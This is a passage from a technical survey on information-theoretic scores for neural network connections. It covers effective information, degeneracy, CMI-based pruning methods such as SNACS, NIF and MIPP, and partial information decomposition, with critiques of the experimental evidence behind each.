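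The curve also depends only on a connection's weight and the activation function, so using it to score individual connections just puts the weight on a different scale. Two connections with the same weight and activation function get the same score, even if one sender is inactive on every real input and the other is the network's only source of information about some distinction.

#### Sensitivity and degeneracy

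To describe a layer, Marrow and colleagues add up the scores of all its connections, each computed as if the others did not exist. They call the sum sensitivity:

sensitivity = Σ I(t_i;t_j) | do(i = H^max)

The sum runs over every sender i and receiver j, and t_i and t_j are their binned activations. When several connections lead into one receiver, their signals mix, and the joint EI usually falls short of this sum. The shortfall is the degeneracy:

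degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

Suppose the two-input example has Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise. Each connection alone would transmit ½ log2(1.1/0.1) = 1.730 bits, so the sensitivity is 3.459 bits. Both together transmit ½ log2(2.1/0.1) = 2.196 bits. The degeneracy is the difference, 1.263 bits. An observer of the receiver sees only the sum of the two signals and cannot fully determine how much each sender contributed.

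For a single connection, sensitivity and EI are equal, so its degeneracy is zero by construction. In the example, the 1.263 bits arise because the two connections end at the same neuron, and the definition has no rule for dividing the bits between them. Degeneracy therefore describes how much the connections in a layer interfere with one another, but not which of them is dispensable.

Degeneracy is also a different kind of overlap from redundancy in the data. Because the noise drives the senders independently, the degeneracy is 1.263 bits whether the senders' real activations have a correlation of 0 or 0.99. Degeneracy can also be negative. In the ReLU neuron that computes AND, neither input can activate the receiver alone, so the sensitivity is zero. The joint EI is 0.811 bits, so the degeneracy is −0.811 bits.

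Marrow and colleagues use a further quantity for joint effects. They again add up the information between each sender and each receiver, but this time while all the senders are receiving noise. They call the result EI_parts and subtract it from EI:

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts

A positive φ_feedforward means that the senders' joint state gives more information about the receivers than the sender-receiver pairs do separately. In the Gaussian example, EI_parts is 0.933 bits and φ_feedforward is 1.263 bits, the same as the degeneracy. Degeneracy is the loss relative to what each connection would transmit undisturbed, while φ_feedforward is the gain over what each transmits amid interference. It would be rash to read the loss as evidence of waste or the gain as evidence of cooperation.

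#### Experiments on two small networks

Marrow and colleagues tracked EI during training in two kinds of network. One, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons, classified iris flowers into three species from four measurements. The other, with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons, classified MNIST digits. To keep the calculation feasible, they shrank the images from 28×28 pixels to 5×5 and used only the digits 0 to 4. The main networks had sigmoid neurons without biases, and each task had three runs from different starting weights. They computed each EI value from 10^7 noise samples.

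EI changed most while the classification error was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat later, when the networks were only fitting peculiarities of the training examples. Versions with tanh and ReLU neurons behaved broadly alike. Marrow and colleagues also plotted each layer's degeneracy against its sensitivity, in what they call the causal plane. The layers of the digit network moved further in this plane and grew more different from one another than those of the iris network. In many runs, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy later. When the digit network had five hidden layers, more than it needed, all five barely moved.

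They take this as a sign that a network's structure comes to match the complexity of its task. The evidence is weak because it consists of three runs for each of two tasks, compared by eye, and the two networks also differ in size, number of epochs and batch size. It is not very surprising that EI changes when learning is fastest, since EI is a function of the weights and the weights change most then.

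The number of samples limits the method more severely. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, reports tests of convergence. With eight bins per neuron, full EI rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, and it levelled off by 10^7 samples only in layers up to six neurons wide. This is because wider layers have many more joint states. Six neurons have 8^6, or 262,144, so 10^7 samples give an average of about 38 per state, whereas 25 neurons have about 4 × 10^22 states. The first layer of the digit network has 25 senders, so the statement that 10^7 samples were enough for all the networks is hard to reconcile with the supplement.

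EI_parts is much easier to compute because it needs only pairs of neurons. Mattsson and colleagues computed it for a layer with 30 senders and 30 receivers, although this could take millions of samples with 256 bins. For larger layers, they measured EI_parts on 100,000 to 2 million samples, fitted the curve A/s^α + C, where s is the number of samples, and extrapolated to s = 10^15.

Their results for that layer were about the same for different numbers of bins, as long as there were enough. The published paper cites this convergence against the view that mutual information in a deterministic system is always infinite, and argues that it is infinite only with infinitely many bins. EI_parts does stay finite as bins are added, but for a different reason. It measures one sender at a time, and the other 29 vary unobserved and act as noise, as X2 did in the Gaussian example. A single isolated connection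 has no such noise, so its EI grows by about 1 bit each time the number of bins doubles and is finite only because that number is fixed.

### Objections to uniform noise, and later uses

The choice of uniform noise has drawn more criticism than any other part of EI. The usual defence, given in the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), is that someone with no prior information about a variable should assume the distribution with the highest entropy. That distribution is unique for a variable with finitely many values, but *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) had already objected that it is not unique for continuous variables. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy for a fixed range, and the Gaussian has the highest for a fixed mean and variance. No principle determines which to fix. A sigmoid neuron has a natural range from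 0 to 1, but a ReLU neuron has no upper limit, and no uniform distribution covers an infinite range.

*An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) chooses an interval of length L for the noise. For one connection with weight w and a little receiver noise of variance v, the receiver's signal is spread over a length of about |w|·L, so EI is close to log2(|w|·L) − ½ log2(2πe·v). Doubling L adds 1 bit to every linear connection, so the differences between them stay the same. The differences do change for neurons that saturate, because a wider interval drives some further into saturation than others.

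*Causal Geometry* (2020) treats the dependence as legitimate and ties EI to the interventions that an experimenter can actually make. On that view, a score describes a network together with a set of possible interventions. A programmer can set any activation in an artificial network to any number, so practical limits do not determine which interventions to use. Drawing from the activations that occur in the data is the better choice for studying the network's normal operation.

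Most of the later papers that build on EI concern causal emergence, the idea that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relations than a detailed one. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), for instance, searches for the coarse description with the highest EI. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) uses EI in a theoretical account of grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. It argues that EI is low at first because memorising and generalising mechanisms compete. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) acknowledges that the original theory needed the uniform distribution to detect emergence at all. The paper still recommends that distribution, but its revised theory can detect emergence without it, even with the distribution observed in the system.

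## Scoring a connection against the other inputs to the same neuron

Effective information leaves the data out. The most direct way to look for unique connections keeps the data and conditions on the rest of the layer. For a receiver i and a sender j, the score is

η(i,j) = I(receiver i; sender j | all other senders in the layer)

One runs the trained network on a sample of inputs, records the activations of two neighbouring layers, and calculates η for every pair of sender and receiver. One then removes the connections with the lowest scores and retrains the network so that the remaining weights can adjust.

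Engineers have tried this mainly on convolutional networks, which process images. Their basic unit is a filter, a small pattern of weights that slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The connection between two filters is a small grid of weights, often 3×3, so one score typically covers nine weights.

### MINT and SNACS

*MINT* (2020), short for Mutual Information-based Neuron Trimming, scores the connections between neighbouring layers in this way. *Slimming Neural Networks Using Adaptive Connectivity Scores* (2020), by Ganesh, Blanchard and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MINT, refined the method and called the result SNACS. Both methods replace Shannon's logarithmic measure with a geometric version of conditional mutual information (CMI). It ranges from 0, when the sender and receiver are independent given the other senders, to 1, when their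 dependence is as strong as possible.

For each pair of neighbouring layers, SNACS goes through these steps:

1. Set γ, the largest share of its incoming connections that the receiving layer may lose.
2. Take a receiving filter, unless it is on a list of protected filters.
3. Compute η for each of its senders, given the activations of all the other senders.
4. Mark the connection for removal if η is no higher than a threshold δ and the layer has not yet reached γ.

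After processing all layers, SNACS sets the marked weights to zero and retrains the network once. *MINT* also uses a threshold and a limit per layer, but it takes its limits from earlier pruning papers and does not protect any filters.

Scoring every connection separately takes a lot of computation. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, has layers in which 512 filters receive input from 512 others, giving 262,144 connections per layer. Both methods therefore sort the filters of a layer into groups and score pairs of groups. With 64 groups per layer, only 4,096 scores remain, each covering 64 connections. More groups give a finer ranking but take longer. With few groups, a useful filter can cause seven idle filters in its group to be kept, or be removed along with them.

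#### Scaling by the weight

SNACS can also multiply the dependence by a function φ of the weight or the activations:

I_φ(X;Y|Z) = E[φ · g(t)], where t = p(x,y|z) / [p(x|z) p(y|z)] and g(t) = (t − 1)² / [2(t + 1)]

For a given z, t is the ratio of how often x and y occur together to how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, t = 1 and g = 0. The average E is taken over z and over independent draws of x and y for that z. Setting φ = 1 gives the plain geometric CMI.

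Ganesh and colleagues compared seven choices of φ with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each choice, they looked for the largest share of parameters (mostly weights) they could remove while keeping accuracy at or above 93.43%, the level *MINT* had reached.

| Scaling function φ | Parameters removed |
|---|---|
| None (φ = 1) | 84.02% |
| Size of the weights | 84.12% |
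| Size of the weights, squared | 84.17% |
| exp(−weights²/2) | 84.46% |
| Size of the activations | 76.13% |
| Size of the weights × size of the activations | 82.59% |
| exp(−weights² × activations²/2) | 76.99% |

They adopted exp(−weights²/2), which equals 1 for a weight of zero and 0.61 for a weight of 1. It therefore lowers the scores of connections with large weights and makes their removal more likely. Venkatesh and colleagues did the reverse, multiplying their information score by the size of the weight. The scalings in the second and third rows of the table also favour large weights, and they too did slightly better than no scaling. Since opposite corrections both gain less than half a percentage point, there is little reason to think that the weight matters here. The runs also differed slightly in δ and in their layer limits, which could account for such small gains.

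#### Limits per layer and protected filters

To set the limits γ, SNACS trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to predict the image labels from a layer's activations. It then prunes the layer by 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, and tests the classifier on the new activations each time. A layer's limit is the highest level of pruning at which the classifier still meets a required accuracy. SNACS uses the same required accuracy for all layers, chosen so that the limits add up to the desired reduction for the whole network. Each test takes about 36 seconds, or roughly an hour for the 99 levels of one layer, and the tests can run in parallel. Retraining the network for every combination of limits would be impractical.

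In their main experiments, Ganesh and colleagues dropped δ and pruned every layer up to its limit. The classifier, which uses the labels, then determined how many connections each layer lost, and the CMI determined which ones.

The method protects the filters with the highest "sensitivity", which depends on weights alone. A filter's sensitivity is the sum of its shares of the incoming weight to each filter in the next layer. On ResNet56, a 56-layer network with shortcuts between layers, protection raised the share of removed parameters from 68.59% to 68.96% and accuracy from 93.38% to 93.41%. When Ganesh and colleagues varied the protected share of one layer between 30% and 60%, accuracy moved between 92.71% and 93.41% with no steady trend, so the 0.03-point gain is not evidence by itself that protection improves accuracy.

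#### Results and run time

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (ILSVRC2012), which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet network was ResNet50, from the same family of networks as ResNet56.

| Network and data | Original accuracy | MINT: removed / accuracy | SNACS: removed / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.98% | 83.46% / 93.43% | 96.16% / 91.06% |
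| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.55% | 57.01% / 93.02% | 68.59% / 93.38% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.13% | 49.62% / 71.05% | 55.10% / 74.65% |

On ResNet50, SNACS also removed 68.80% of the parameters and kept 72.36% accuracy, better than MINT on both measures. A method that ranks whole filters by the size of their weights removed 64.00% of the parameters from VGG16 at 93.40% accuracy, much less than MINT removed at about the same accuracy. But Network Slimming, which penalises unneeded channels during training, removed 88.52% and kept 93.80% accuracy, so it did better than MINT without measuring any information between neurons.

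SNACS's new estimator ran 17 to 27 times as fast as the one in *MINT* on the ninth convolutional layer of VGG16, with 16 to 256 groups and 2,000 sample images.

Ganesh and colleagues tested the estimator's accuracy on artificial Gaussian data. The error fell as the number of samples rose from 500 to 25,000, but the condition had only two dimensions in that test. With 5,000 samples, the error rose as the number of dimensions increased from 3 to 50. In a VGG16 layer, the condition can include 511 other filters, which is far beyond the tested range.

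### Neural Information Flow

A year before *MINT*, Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoided such large conditions by using only pairs of variables. Their score, Neural Information Flow (NIF), starts from the information that the senders give about the receiver, called relevance, and subtracts the overlap between senders:

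NIF = relevance − β · Σ I(Xi;Xj), summed over all senders j that come before i

The idea comes from feature selection, the choice of input variables for a statistical model. *Large Language Model Pruning* (2024) describes a well-known rule of this type, which looks for features that tell much about the label and little about one another. In the published NIF formula, the relevance term refers to the whole input X, which would give every sender the same relevance. To score senders individually, one has to use I(Xi;Y) instead, and the comparison with CMI is then exact. If X<i stands for all senders before i, the chain rule gives

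I(Xi;Y|X<i) = I(Xi;Y) − I(Xi;X<i) + I(Xi;X<i|Y)

NIF leaves out the last term, the dependence between senders that appears only once the receiver is known. In XOR, that term accounts for the entire bit of information the two inputs jointly carry about Y, so NIF gives both inputs a score of zero. When Y is 1, for example, the inputs differ, so either one determines the other.

The second departure is that NIF adds up overlaps pair by pair. With β = 1, three identical one-bit senders would score 1, 0 and −1 bits, because NIF subtracts the third sender's only bit twice.

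Davis and colleagues assume that mutual information is "composable" and that entropy is non-decreasing, but they define neither term. If the first assumption means that the contributions of single senders add up to the total, XOR is a counterexample. If the second refers to successive layers, it is a strong assumption for a network without noise, because each layer can preserve or lose entropy but cannot add any. A ReLU that maps many different sums to zero usually loses some.

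The choice of β matters even more. Davis and colleagues set it to 0.0005 by cross-validation. At that value, an exact copy of a one-bit sender scores 0.9995 bits instead of 1, so the score is almost the same as ordinary mutual information.

The pruning tests used small networks for two data sets, iris flowers and banknotes, with original accuracies above 96%. Setting the weights with the lowest NIF to zero reduced accuracy only slightly at first. Accuracy on the iris data eventually fell to about 33%, the same as guessing among three species. In one network, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central to the prediction, because ReLU held the other two at zero. Inactive neurons can be found by looking at their activations, so this is weak evidence that NIF detects redundancy.

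### What to condition on

The conditioning set determines what counts as unique. Suppose a receiver gets four binary signals. A and B are independent fair bits, A′ is a copy of A, and C is 1 when A and B differ. The receiver computes

Y = 0.5·A + 0.5·A′ + 2·B + 0.01·C

Y takes four equally likely values and so has an entropy of 2 bits. The scores of the four connections depend entirely on what the observer already knows:

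| Sender | Nothing known | One rival known (lowest score) | All other senders known | Senders already kept known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A′ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A score that conditions on none of the other inputs is ordinary mutual information and cannot detect redundancy. It takes little compute, and several pruning methods use it. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) feeds a network chosen inputs instead of data, sorts the activations of each pair of linked neurons into bins, and computes their mutual information. It scores each neuron by summing these values over the incoming links that remain after the previous layer is pruned. Fan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Layer-wise Model Pruning based on Mutual Information*, work from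 the output back to the input and keep the neurons that share the most information with neurons already kept in the layer above. The target therefore depends on earlier pruning decisions, but two duplicate neurons in the same layer can still both score highly.

Conditioning on one other input at a time and keeping the lowest result detects that the copy A′ is redundant. It misses the redundancy of C, which A and B together determine, because neither A nor B alone carries any information about C.

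Conditioning on the whole layer, as SNACS does, detects every redundancy, including those that involve many senders. In the example, any three senders determine the fourth, so none contributes unique information and all four score zero.

The last column uses a growing set, conditioning each sender on those before it in the order A, A′, B, C. The scores add up to 2 bits, the full entropy of Y, and a threshold keeps just A and B. But the result depends on the order. Starting with A and C would have kept those two and dropped B.

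Vu-Van, Du Thanh and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning Deep Convolutional Neural Network Using Conditional Mutual Information*, determine the order from the data. Their target is the network's output, so they score whole filters. Starting from an empty list, they repeatedly add the filter whose feature map, together with those already listed, gives the most information about the output. After each addition, they compute the conditional mutual information (CMI) between the output and all the remaining maps, given the listed ones. When this value is low enough, the remaining maps become candidates for removal. Because the value covers these maps jointly, it includes any synergy among them. An XOR pair still outside the list contributes its full bit, although each map alone would score zero.

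Choosing a CMI cutoff for removing filters proved difficult. Vu-Van and colleagues report that keeping only the filters selected by an earlier version of this method, which used a permutation test as its stopping rule, cut accuracy by more than 80%. They instead look for a bend in the curve of CMI values or divide the values into clusters. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, this removed 36.15% of the filters and 26.83% of the parameters, and accuracy fell by 0.32 points.

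Vu-Van and colleagues also condition on filters kept in other layers, which creates a problem in a network without noise. If the previous layer is still complete, its activations determine everything in the current layer, so every conditional mutual information (CMI) score is exactly zero. The true score can be positive only if pruning has already removed something from the previous layer. They argue that conditioning on one neighbouring layer is equivalent to conditioning on all layers considered so far, since each layer depends only on the one before it. That holds for complete layers, but a selection of filters from one layer may lack information that a selection from an earlier layer still has.

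### Duplicate senders

A connection with a whole-layer CMI of zero is superfluous only as long as all the others stay, so zero scores are not enough to justify removing several connections at once. SNACS always conditions on all the other senders, even those already marked for removal. A single threshold therefore removes both connections in the copy example, unless the layer limit, the list of protected filters or an error in the estimate keeps one of them.

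A CMI threshold can remove both senders even when they are not exact copies. In the earlier Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.99 and noise variance of 0.1, each sender had a CMI of 0.13 bits. A threshold of 0.2 bits would remove both and lose the 2.67 bits they supply together.

Removing one connection at a time and recomputing the scores avoids this. By the chain rule, each removal lowers the total information from the current senders by exactly the removed connection's CMI, so removing a connection with a CMI of zero loses nothing. This holds at every step because the scores are recomputed for the smaller set. In the four-sender example, one can remove A′ and then C, after which A and B score 1 bit each and the process stops.

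Removing senders one at a time and rescoring the rest after each removal takes far more computation than scoring them all once. For a receiver with 512 senders, it can require up to 131,328 scores instead of 512. *2PFPCE* (2018) was an early method that worked step by step. Its first phase removed filters one at a time, with further training to keep the loss of accuracy within a set limit. It used conditional entropy instead of mutual information because, according to the paper, mutual information cannot distinguish simple deterministic functions from complicated ones.

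Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning*, made this remedy the core of their method, MIPP. It removes a neuron when, given the neurons still present, its activation tells nothing more about the next layer. The aim is to keep the information between neighbouring layers constant:

I(pruned layer; next layer) = I(full layer; next layer)

Westphal and colleagues argue that no fixed ranking can achieve this, because a neuron's value changes as other neurons are removed. In an artificial network with redundant neurons, MIPP was the only method they compared that found a useful selection. MIPP scores each neuron against the whole next layer, so it cannot show that a neuron matters to one receiving neuron but is unnecessary for another.

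They also prove that the equation holds exactly when some function can reconstruct the next layer from the remaining neurons, and infer that retraining can repair the pruned network. For activations with finitely many values, the proof is simple, since both sides equal the entropy of the next layer only if the remaining neurons determine it. With continuous activations, both sides may be infinite, and equality then doesn't guarantee that such a function exists. For example, if two receivers each copy a different continuous sender, one sender alone gives infinite information about the pair, but it can't be used to reconstruct the second receiver.

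Even when the inputs that remain after pruning determine Y, the network may be unable to compute Y from them. In the four-sender example, A and C are enough to determine Y, but if pruning keeps those two, the receiver would have to recover B by computing the XOR of A and C, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do with any weights.

### What the scores rank

In a layer without noise, the exact CMI of a connection is often either zero or infinite. If the receiver has an invertible activation function, the geometric version only replaces the infinite values with 1.

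ReLU produces values in between, and the exact score then measures how often the receiver is active, which depends largely on its bias and its other inputs. Suppose that, once the other senders are known, the receiver is active for half of the sender's possible values and silent for the rest. The geometric CMI is then exactly 2/3. If the receiver is active for 90% of the values, the geometric CMI is 0.98. The size of the weight and the strength of the response do not affect the score.

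The thresholds in SNACS are consistent with scores crowding near the maximum. In the VGG16 run without scaling, δ was 0.9865. A connection survived only if it scored above that value, led into a layer exempt from pruning, or belonged to a layer that had already reached its pruning limit. Any ranking among the connections above the threshold therefore depends on differences of less than 0.0135.

Some connections with the same exact score get different estimated scores. The SNACS estimator sorts activations into cells of a fixed width, so a sender that changes its receiver's activation only slightly may appear to have no effect. This makes the ranking more sensible for pruning, since tiny responses rarely matter, but the scores then depend on the cell width, the number of samples and the grouping of filters as well as on the network.

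MIPP has the same problem. A single activation at full precision usually identifies which image in a finite data set produced it, so MIPP could delete all but one neuron and still satisfy its equation.

### Accuracy after retraining as evidence

Researchers usually defend these scores by citing the pruned network's accuracy, which they measure after retraining. Ganesh and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 networks for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), as many as in the original training. They also added label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. For ResNet56, they raised the initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1. The pruned ResNet56 ended up 0.83 points more accurate than the original with less than a third of its parameters. The CMI scores probably don't explain that improvement. A fair comparison would retrain the unpruned network in the same way.

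The share of connections removed from each layer may also explain SNACS's success. Westphal and colleagues cite experiments on methods that prune networks before training, in which other researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. Except at extreme levels of pruning, the networks performed about as well as before, so the share removed from each layer mattered far more than which connections were removed. SNACS derives its layer limits from a classifier trained on labels, so its success may have a similar cause. Removing connections at random within each layer while keeping the same limits would test this, but Ganesh and colleagues do not report such a control. They do note that SNACS and *MINT* distribute their cuts very differently across the layers of ResNet50, so good accuracy does not identify a unique set of superfluous connections.

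MIPP's results raise the same doubt. Westphal and colleagues report that MIPP beats the best competing methods, especially at high levels of pruning, where those methods are more likely to remove an entire layer. Avoiding this requires distributing the cuts well across layers, but it may not require choosing the right neurons within them. MIPP also works on untrained networks, but its success there shows that the remaining neurons are a good basis for training, rather than what information the connections of a trained network carry.

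*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) avoids most of the retraining by readjusting only the output bias after pruning. This adjustment is needed because removing neurons shifts the point at which the classifier switches from one answer to the other. The method selects neurons without labels, using mapping entropy, a measure of how much information is lost when a few neurons stand in for the whole hidden layer. In a network with 30 hidden neurons that sorted handwritten digits into two classes, the choice of neurons made a clear difference under heavy pruning but mattered less as more neurons remained, so even a poor criterion can look good under light pruning.

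### Later methods use larger units

The 2025 and 2026 pruning methods based on mutual information have mostly moved away from single connections. *MI-to-Mid Distilled Compression (M2M-DC)* (2025) removes whole blocks of layers before thinning the rest. It also describes a related method, ITPCC, which prunes channels in groups when shortcuts between layers tie them together. For language models, *Strategic Fusion Optimizes Transformer Compression* (2025) scores entire layers, and *MI-PRUN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores blocks and sequences of blocks.

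Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not working at the level of individual neurons. They object that earlier methods, including *MINT* and MIPP, measure information only between pairs of units and ignore what several units do together. This is wrong about both, since *MINT* conditions on the other senders and MIPP on the remaining neurons. They also object that scoring every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation, which is harder to answer. The number of scores grows with the product of the two layers' widths, and conditioning on the whole layer makes each score harder to estimate as the layer gets wider.

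## Separating unique information from synergy

CMI does not distinguish unique information from synergy. It assigns each input 1 bit both in XOR and in Griffith and Koch's example of a four-state target. Partial information decomposition (PID) tries to distinguish these cases by splitting the information that several sources give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It gives clear answers in some cases, but in others the answer depends on how one defines the parts, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

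### The two-source decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the scheme. For two sources X1 and X2 and a target Y, it has four parts: redundancy R, the unique information U1 and U2 of each source, and synergy S. Three equations link them to ordinary information measures:

I(Y;X1) = R + U1

I(Y;X2) = R + U2

I(Y;X1,X2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

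By the chain rule, the CMI of X1 is the joint information minus I(Y;X2), so

I(Y;X1|X2) = U1 + S

There are three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts must be defined separately. The other three then follow by subtraction.

Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. They first calculate how much each source tells, on average, about one particular value y of the target:

I(Y=y;X) = Σ p(x|y) log2[p(y|x)/p(y)]

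I_min is the smaller of the two sources' figures for each y, averaged over all y. I_min and the other three parts are never negative.

The four-state target exposes a weakness in I_min. Each input bit halves the number of possible states, so it supplies 1 bit of information about every state. The minimum is therefore always 1 bit, and I_min assigns 1 bit of redundancy to two independent inputs that describe different parts of the target. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. I_min depends on how much information each source supplies, but not on whether the sources supply the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* raised this objection and proposed a geometric measure instead.

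### Unique information as a minimum

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts from a betting game. One player sees only X1 and another sees only X2. Each chooses an action, and the reward depends on the action and on the value of Y. X1 has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, the first player can expect to earn more than the second. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as a requirement that someone whose variable has unique information be able to prove it.

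Each player's expected reward depends only on how that player's own variable relates to Y. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that unique information depends only on two joint distributions, that of X1 with Y and that of X2 with Y. How X1 and X2 relate to each other for a given Y should not matter. They consider all joint distributions Q of the three variables that keep those two pairs as they are, and define

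U1 = min over Q of I_Q(Y;X1|X2)

U1 has to be the same for every Q in this family, while the synergy may vary. The CMI under Q is U1 plus the synergy under Q, and synergy cannot be negative, so U1 can't exceed the smallest CMI in the family. Bertschinger and colleagues set U1 equal to that minimum, which assumes that some distribution in the family has no synergy. Under this assumption, the two pairs alone can never prove that synergy exists.

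Any other measure that makes the same assumption about pairs, varies continuously and has no negative parts gives at most as much unique information as this one, and at least as much redundancy and synergy. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* notes that Griffith and Koch reached an equivalent definition in a different way. Finding the minimum is a convex optimisation problem, so it is in principle easy to solve numerically, and *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) provides an iterative algorithm. Continuous activations need a separate estimator.

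#### The AND receiver

AND is small enough to solve by hand. The table gives the probability of each combination for the real receiver and for an imaginary one that keeps both pairs unchanged.

| X1, X2, Y | AND | Imaginary receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In both columns, X1 = 1 occurs with Y = 1 in a quarter of cases and with Y = 0 in another quarter, and the same is true of X2. In the imaginary receiver, however, the two inputs are always equal, so X1 adds nothing once X2 is known and its CMI is zero. CMI cannot be negative, so zero is the minimum and the unique information is zero. All 0.5 bits of AND's real CMI are therefore synergy, and the 0.311 bits that each input gives alone are redundancy.

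The betting game gives the same answer. Both players face the same odds in every bet on Y, so neither can prove an advantage. The same is true whenever two sources have identical joint distributions with the target, and any measure that depends only on those distributions must agree. Anyone who holds that independent inputs cannot carry overlapping information about Y has to reject the assumption that unique information depends only on each source's joint distribution with the target.

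#### Two class detectors

I_min and the later definition both give 0.311 bits of redundancy for AND, but they differ on an example from Williams and Beer. In classifier terms, the example has three equally frequent classes: cat, dog and bird. Neuron X1 is active only for dogs, and X2 only for cats. Each neuron carries 0.918 bits of information about the class, and its CMI with the class given the other neuron is 0.667 bits.

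| Part | I_min | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.585 bits | 0.252 bits |
| Unique to each neuron | 0.333 bits | 0.667 bits |
| Synergy | 0.333 bits | 0 bits |

Williams and Beer attribute the synergy to the third class because only the two neurons together show for certain whether the picture is a bird. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, there is no synergy because the class fixes both activations. No other joint distribution is compatible with the pairs, so the minimum equals the actual CMI. The same is true whenever the target determines at least one of the two sources. CMI equals unique information for a detector that responds to every member of its class and nothing else.

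### What the split changes for a connection

If X1 is removed and X2 stays, the observer loses U1 + S, which is the CMI, however that total is split between U1 and S. The split matters if X2 is removed first, because S disappears with X2 while U1 remains. X1 is then also the only source of the formerly redundant information, R, so it provides its ordinary mutual information, U1 + R.

Unique information is therefore the part of a connection's contribution that does not depend on what happens to its neighbour, and that one can hope to explain without mentioning the neighbour. If a connection's score is all synergy, as in XOR, the pair should be studied as a unit, rather than each connection separately. Adding up CMI scores is also misleading in such cases, because both scores include the same synergy. For example, the two inputs to AND have CMI scores of 0.5 bits each, which add up to 1 bit,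 although the receiver has only 0.811 bits of entropy.

A low figure for unique information is a poor reason to remove anything. Take the noisy Gaussian receiver again, with independent senders of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.1, but now with unequal weights:

Y = 2·X1 + X2 + N

The mutual information with Y is 1.11 bits for X1 and 0.16 bits for X2. The CMI is 2.68 bits for X1 and 1.73 bits for X2. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, a source has no unique information exactly when adding noise to the other source can reproduce the first source's relation to the target. X1 is more strongly correlated with Y than X2 is, so adding the right amount of noise to X1 makes its relation to Y match that of X2. X2 therefore has no unique information, and its whole CMI of 1.73 bits is synergy, even though removing X2 would reduce the variance of the receiver's output by a fifth.

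When more independent Gaussian senders add their signals, a connection has unique information against all the others together only if it contributes more variance to the receiver than the others combined. At most one connection per receiver can meet this condition, and in a layer of 512 equal senders none does, although each has a positive CMI. Pruning by unique information would give no reason to keep any connection in such a layer, while CMI would correctly show that removing any one of them loses information.

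The definition of unique information compares what two observers could achieve separately, whereas a receiving neuron always gets its inputs together. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the better guide for pruning, but separating unique information from synergy is more useful for interpretation.

### Findings in trained networks

Researchers have so far applied these ideas mainly to neurons. Their results show how a layer's activations share information, but do not include scores for individual weights.

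The full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable as sources are added, so some researchers use a coarser quantity called O-information. For n variables, it is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(X1,…,Xn) + Σ [H(Xi) − H(all variables except Xi)]

The value is positive when redundancy dominates in the group and negative when synergy does. For three variables, it equals the difference between mutual information and CMI that Bettencourt and colleagues use.

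O-information improves on an older measure, interaction information, which can fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy when there are more than three variables. Williams and Beer compare two systems, each with a target and three sources. The first is purely synergistic, because the target is the parity of three independent bits and only all three together reveal it. The second is purely redundant, because the sources are all copies of the target. Interaction information is +1 bit for both systems, while O-information is −2 bits for the parity system and +2 bits for the copies.

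O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it can be zero when both are present. Suppose each of two sources contains a shared random bit and a private random bit, and the target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the private ones. There is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so O-information is zero.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance*, used O-information to find redundant and synergistic groups of neurons in a trained classifier. Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last. They suggest that the first layer detects general features such as edges, which many neurons share, while the last contains class-specific features. When they retrained a synergistic sub-network by itself, performance changed very little. As with pruning, this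 is weak evidence about the original network because the sub-network was retrained.

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) uses PID itself, with the class label as the target. Its measure, representational complexity, is low when an observer can read the information about the label from single neurons and high when the observer has to combine many of them. In networks with quantized (low-precision) activations trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and during training.

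The two findings may both be right, even though one has synergy coming to dominate towards the output and the other has information becoming easier to read from few neurons. O-information measures the net balance between redundancy and synergy within a group, whereas representational complexity describes how hard it is to get at the information about the label. Together, though, the findings mean that it is not yet safe to generalise that later layers are more synergistic.

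### Information stored in the weights

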